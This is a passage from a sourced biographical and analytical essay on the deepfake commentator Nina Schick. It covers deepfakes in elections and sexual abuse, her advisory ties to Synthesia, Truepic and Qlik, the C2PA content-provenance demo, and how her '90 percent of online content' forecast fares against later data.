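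Their sample came from a list of known cases, so it could miss recordings that circulated in private messages. It also cannot show how any single fake affected voters. The Alan Turing Institute's security researchers found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had changed the result of the 2024 American election, but they also said the data were too poor to rule it out. The fake recording in Slovakia in 2023 remains the most likely exception.

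The American midterms of November 2026 were different because the campaigns themselves adopted the technology. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) reported a Poynter count that put spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. Republican-affiliated groups placed about 90 percent of the ads. Many campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, but one ad showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue he never gave. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent of which did not disclose it, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, October 2026).

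These figures show that Schick was right to expect synthetic media to become a normal part of politics. They measure spending and disclosure, so they don't show that the ads changed votes. When Wiblin asked her in 2021 whether respectable parties would use synthetic media too, she did not commit herself, replying that politicians had always lied.

Those who think the fear is overblown have a good historical case. People have doctored photographs since the nineteenth century, and Photoshop did not destroy trust in news pictures. Habgood-Coote argues that readers trust press photographs because editors punish photographers who fake them, which editors can still do when forgery is easy. In a *New Yorker* passage reproduced in Freethought Blogs' *How dangerous are deepfakes?* (2023), the historian Daniel Immerwahr argued that realistic AI videos that deceive people "barely exist". He thought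 most political deepfakes worked more like cartoons, which please people who already agree with them.

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, makes the best argument on the other side. A video is good evidence of an event only if it would probably not exist without the event. As convincing fakes multiply, every video, including real ones, becomes weaker evidence. Schick adds that Photoshop is a poor comparison, because AI can now clone a voice from a few seconds of speech and almost anyone can use the technology.

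Habgood-Coote's answer works well for newspapers and broadcasters, which have reputations to lose. It is less reassuring about clips from anonymous accounts, which are now a large part of what people watch. Still, after three US election cycles, the evidence for general confusion is much stronger than the evidence that a deepfake has decided an election.

### Sexual abuse

Schick's warning about pornography has come true much more clearly. In 2019 the company Deeptrace, later Sensity, counted almost 15,000 deepfake videos online and found that 96 percent were pornographic. In an article for The Daily Beast, *How You Can End Up in a Porn Without Even Knowing It*, Schick called such videos a threat to civil liberties that "starts in porn". She expected the abuse to spread from celebrities to ordinary women and to become a way of silencing them. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub had already suffered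 this in 2018, when opponents circulated a pornographic deepfake of her.

By the time of the 2021 interview, Schick could cite an investigation by the researcher Henry Ajder into a bot on the messaging service Telegram. Users sent the bot a photograph of a clothed woman and received a fake nude. People had shared more than 100,000 of these images in public channels, including some of children. A woman can suffer humiliation and threats even when every viewer knows the image is fake, so the usual reassurances about deepfakes in politics don't apply here.

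When Wiblin asked about a legal ban, Schick was wary of piecemeal laws against deepfakes and raised consent as a possible guiding principle. American legislators later took a similar approach in the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. The act also gave platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a complaint.

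The abuse continued on a larger scale. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women in photographs posted on the site. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

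## Adviser, speaker and forecaster on generative AI

After her book on deepfakes came out, Schick began advising Synthesia, which makes synthetic video, and Truepic, which helps people identify it. She works with them through her own firm, Tamang Ventures, and also gives paid talks on AI to corporate audiences.

### Tamang Ventures

Champions Speakers says Schick founded Tamang Ventures in 2018, the year she was director of data and polling at Rasmussen Global. The agency's CV for her is the only source for the date, and no known company record confirms it.

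Truepic called Tamang "an advisory and creative firm focused on Gen AI" in its press release *First Digitally Transparent “Deepfake” Video Charts Path to More Authentic Internet* (2023). Champions Speakers calls it "a generative AI company", but there is no evidence that it builds AI systems. In an article for Google's marketing site, Schick described her business as a "lean team" that uses AI tools to produce its own content.

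According to the *Advisory Portfolio* on Schick's website, Tamang holds "active advisory and equity positions" in the companies it works with. Schick doesn't disclose the size of these stakes or say which companies she owns shares in. Her website lists values of $4 billion for Synthesia and $12 billion for Qlik, but those figures are for the whole companies.

Synthesia, a London company, sells software that turns a written script into a video of an artificial presenter. Large companies use it for training and internal announcements because they can produce the same video in many languages without hiring actors or a studio. According to Champions Speakers, Schick's role at Synthesia began in 2022. She had interviewed the company's chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, for her book two years earlier.

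In 2021, according to the same agency, she began advising Truepic, which makes software that records where a photograph or video came from. Truepic told a Senate committee that its customers include firms that check the identity of businesses buying credit reports. It has also worked with Microsoft to document damage to Ukraine's cultural heritage.

Schick is a founding member of the AI Council at Qlik, which sells software for analysing company data. The council is a group of outside experts on subjects such as ethics, policy and national security. Speakers Corner, another agency, says she advises Qlik on AI trends, legislation and ethical practice. According to her website, her positions "are not advisory board roles", but her seat on this council closely resembles one.

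### Content provenance and the signed deepfake

Content provenance is a signed record attached to a media file that shows where the file came from and how people have changed it. The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, Truepic and others formed in 2021.

In April 2023 Truepic, the Amsterdam studio Revel.ai and Schick released a short video called "Mirror of Reflection" to demonstrate the standard. The woman speaking in it is an AI-made copy of Schick. Truepic's *What happens if real is actually fake?* and an interview with its chief executive, Jeff McGregor, by Hendrix (2023), in *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media*, explain the process:

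1. Revel.ai filmed Schick from many angles with several cameras.
2. The studio trained an AI model on the footage and used it to generate the video.
3. Truepic's software added a record to the file stating that AI had generated the content, that Revel.ai had made it, and when.
4. The software signed the record with a digital certificate unique to that file.
5. Viewers could read the record by moving the cursor over an icon in the corner of the video.

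To sign a file, the software computes a hash, a short string of characters that depends on the picture and sound. It then signs the hash and the record with a private key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone alters even one frame, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. Compatible editing software avoids this by adding a new signed entry for each change. Websites use similar certificates to prove their identity to a browser.

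A valid signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since. It can't show that the record is true, as America's National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts explain in *Content Credentials* (2025). Viewers of the Schick video have to trust Revel.ai's word that AI generated it, although Truepic says they can know this with "100% certainty". The studio had no obvious reason to pass off real footage as AI-generated.

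The system's main weakness is that signing is voluntary. Forgers won't label their own work, and people can strip the record from a file, deliberately or not. The agencies therefore recommend adding a hidden watermark and storing a digital fingerprint of the file, so software can recover a lost record.

Axios' *A convincing AI-made video that tells on itself* (2023) raised the more basic objection that labelling a few fakes does little good while most real footage has no label. McGregor agreed that most content would need a label. Schick answered, "It's time to sign all digital content!" Signing everything would help newspapers and broadcasters, but it could hurt a witness who films a crime and has good reason to stay anonymous. The security agencies warn that once signing becomes common, people may distrust any file without a signature.

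No social media platform or browser company had joined C2PA when McGregor spoke to Hendrix in 2023. The coalition had more than 200 members by January 2025, including Google and Meta. Truepic has since told the Senate that companies use the credentials on YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn. Even so, most people are unlikely to find a provenance record on a video they see.

### The 90 percent forecast

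Schick's best-known forecast is that AI will generate 90 percent of online content. It began as another person's estimate about video, and both the subject and the deadline changed as people repeated it:

- In her 2020 book, Schick reported Riparbelli's belief that synthetic video might account for up to 90 percent of all video content in as little as three to five years. Reason's *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic* quotes the passage.
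- In *We need to talk about data*, an article for the accountants' body ICAEW, she attributed the estimate to "some experts" and extended the period to between five and seven years. She allowed that it might be "ambitious".
- In April 2021 she told Wiblin and Harris that some experts expected up to 90 percent of audiovisual content online to be synthetic by the end of the decade. She called this "a really punchy stat".
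- The EU's police agency wrote in Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) that, according to experts, as much as 90 percent of all online content might be synthetic by 2026.
- In January 2023 Schick told Yahoo Finance that AI might generate 90 percent of online content by 2025, according to PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025*. At the CES technology show that month, she said AI might generate that share "at least in part", as RightsTech's *CES* reported.
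- Later biographies give 2030. SAG-AFTRA says her book predicted that AI would generate more than 90 percent of online content by then, although Riparbelli's estimate in the book had a much earlier deadline.

Europol's only source was Schick's book. Europol attributed one businessman's estimate to "experts" and extended it from video to everything online. The New York Times then cited Europol for the figure. Europol had written "may be", but an article by Maggie Harrison appeared under the headline "Experts: 90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026". As late as September 2026, the University of Technology Sydney published an article that put Europol's forecast at 92 percent (UTS, 2026).

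Schick contributed to the confusion, though she isn't responsible for Europol's mistakes. In her book, she named Riparbelli and his company, so readers could see that he had a commercial interest in the forecast. The phrase "some experts" left that information out. In January 2023 she presented the broadest version of the forecast as her own view, with an earlier deadline than Europol's.

By then she was also advising Synthesia, which PetaPixel's report did not mention. Synthesia sells synthetic videos and Truepic sells a way to identify them, so both benefit if customers expect synthetic media to be everywhere. Her forecasts of its spread therefore need independent checking.

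Her ties to the companies are not evidence that she changed her views for money. She told a marketing conference in October 2020 that provenance would become more important and might require a digital watermark, according to WARC, an advertising research service. That was before the date the agency gives for her work with Truepic. She also praised Synthesia to Wiblin and Harris in 2021, the year before she became its adviser. Her website lists both companies.

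### Testing the forecast

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, provides the most useful test. Graphite took a random sample of 55,400 English-language articles and listicles from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. All were at least 100 words long and had publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite used three detection programs, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, to estimate whether AI had produced most of each article, and averaged their results.

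Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI was producing 35.9 percent of new articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reported in May 2026 that the share had reached 48 percent within two years and had since stayed at about half. Graphite put it at 49.9 percent for the first quarter of 2026.

AI detectors have a poor reputation, so Graphite tested them first. Each wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written. Each also missed, on average, fewer than 2 percent of the articles Graphite generated with three recent AI models. Graphite did not test articles drafted by AI and then rewritten by a person, which are now common. Some paywalled sites also block Common Crawl, the archive Graphite used, so people may write a larger share of articles than it found, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't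 overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study of all kinds of web pages, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure. In a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, 10 percent showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages that had appeared since ChatGPT's release, the share was more than a third.

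The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Graphite's latest figure covers only new articles, which AI can produce cheaply. Pew also counted other kinds of page and many pages older than ChatGPT. Even if AI wrote every new page from tomorrow, its share of the whole web would take years to reach 90 percent. But the studies are not fully independent, since both used Common Crawl and a Pangram detector.

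AI's share of what people see also differs from its share of what is published. In a separate study that UTS describes, Graphite found that AI had generated only 14 percent of the articles that ranked in Google search. Similarly, on the music streaming service Deezer, fully AI-generated tracks make up a large share of new uploads but a very small share of plays.

Schick's forecast for 2025 was therefore wrong. Even on Graphite's measure, the most favourable to her, AI was producing only 50.9 percent of new articles at the end of that year. Europol's version for 2026 was also wrong. The "at least in part" version is almost impossible to test, because it could include an article whose author used AI to correct the grammar. Neither Graphite nor Pew measured video, so their data can't confirm or refute Riparbelli's original estimate. But there is no sign that synthetic video came close to 90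 percent by 2025, the latest date he gave.

It is too early to judge the 2030 version of Schick's forecast. The share of articles generated by AI has been level since early 2025, which counts against it, but video and images could follow a different course. Schick deserves credit for the direction of her forecast. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT made the idea familiar, she was telling general readers that AI would produce a large part of what they saw online.

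### From deepfakes to business advice

Schick was already talking about business opportunities when she published her warning about deepfakes. At the marketing conference in October 2020, she said a chief executive would soon be able to address staff in many languages with a few clicks. In the same talk she called synthetic media the most sophisticated tool of disinformation yet. The following April she told Wiblin and Harris that deepfakes had led her to a much larger subject, the "synthetic future", on which she was advising companies.

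After that, more of her work was for business. Her Substack newsletter, *The Era of Generative AI*, began in 2022, according to the speaking agency Champions Speakers. Another agency, AAE Speakers, says the newsletter's community has grown to more than 100,000 members, though no independent count supports this. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 created a large market for people who could explain the technology to managers. By 2023 Champions Speakers was offering Schick's talks on generative AI strategy, the future of work and AI investment, and it reported a five-star rating for her across 23 events that year.

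She told companies to prepare for a change larger than the internet. In a Dataconomy interview introduced by Poughia (2025) in *Conversations with Trailblazing Women*, she described generative AI as "almost a combustion engine for all human creative and intelligent activity". She advised companies to set up a working group and think about long-term gains, promising that a business that did so "will be transformed". In her article for Google, she told marketers that AI would let small firms compete with rivals with much larger production budgets. She also urged marketers to tell customers when they used AI.

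Schick told Dataconomy that she has no technical background. Her background suits talks on politics and power better than forecasts of how fast a technology will spread. She correctly predicted some short-term changes. In January 2023 she told Yahoo Finance that the latest AI tools would look "quite quaint" by the end of the year, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 that March. She also expected people to see ChatGPT as just another tool within a few months, but it remained the best-known product in the field.

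Executive Speakers, an American agency, now lists her fee as $50,000 to $100,000 for a talk in person and $20,000 to $30,000 online. These are asking prices, but they suggest strong demand. Her publicity has also become grander. According to her website, she spent seven years at CNN, Bloomberg and Sky "not as a commentator, but as a primary intelligence source". Champions Speakers lists the CNN job as "Political Commentator". Her website also says her book introduced the idea of the Infocalypse, though in the book she credits Aviv Ovadya.

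### Industrial Intelligence

By 2025 Schick had a new theme, which she calls Industrial Intelligence, now also the name of her Substack. On the *Industrial Intelligence* page of her website, she argues that intelligence is being manufactured for the first time, "separated from biology" and made from energy and computing power. She says it also depends on public trust. She wants leaders to ask what will happen when intelligence becomes abundant and almost free.

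Her biography emphasises national power more. It describes AI as "the definitive engine of hard power" and predicts that the countries and companies that control energy, chips and computing power will define the next century. The description of the newsletter on her website adds manufacturing capacity to the list. Others share her picture of intelligence as a factory product. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has long called data centres "AI factories".

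In an interview with TechInformed (2025) at a Qlik conference, she said AI was bringing about a "redistribution of global power" and described a race to build infrastructure, chiefly between the United States and China. She said countries needed energy, data centres, networks and capital, but most of all talent. In her talks for Executive Speakers, she treats American tariffs and export controls as part of a struggle over the whole supply chain, and asks whether China is building a separate one.

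Her figures on energy need checking. The description of one of her talks says AI could use 20 percent of the world's electricity by 2030 and raises the question of whether nuclear power is the only viable solution. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, would use just under 3 percent by then. AI can still strain the grid where many data centres are close together, but that is a local problem, much smaller than her figure implies.

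Schick is more worried about people misusing AI than about AI escaping human control. She told TechInformed that the immediate dangers come from bad actors rather than hypothetical extinction scenarios, and that "we need AI to defend against AI". In the Google article she called it misleading to describe AI as an autonomous force, because people design and create these systems. This is a weak argument, since engineers design how a model learns but do not choose everything it learns to do. Her concern about misuse has better support, especially from documented cases of sexual deepfakes.

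Schick wants people to be able to see where an AI system's data came from, learn how it reached a decision and verify the answer, and she expects regulators to require this. Documenting the data is easier than explaining the decision, because even a model's developers often can't say exactly why it gave a particular answer.

The best objection to Industrial Intelligence is that using a technology well may matter more than producing it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained more from past industrial revolutions by spreading new technologies throughout their economies than by dominating the newest industries. If this holds for AI, a country with few data centres but many skilled users could do very well. Schick's own prediction that intelligence will become nearly free strengthens the objection, because a supplier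 has little power over customers who can buy the same thing cheaply elsewhere.

Her thesis holds up better for advanced chips. Very few companies can make them, and since 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict China's supply. Even cheap AI services still need these chips to train and run their models.

Schick's investments give her little direct stake in this argument. Synthesia makes videos, Qlik analyses data and Truepic authenticates files. Her website describes her companies as "constructing the infrastructure of intelligence", but none of them mainly generates electricity, makes chips or builds data centres, the industries at the centre of her thesis. Her work with them gives her first-hand knowledge of how companies use AI, but much less of those industries.
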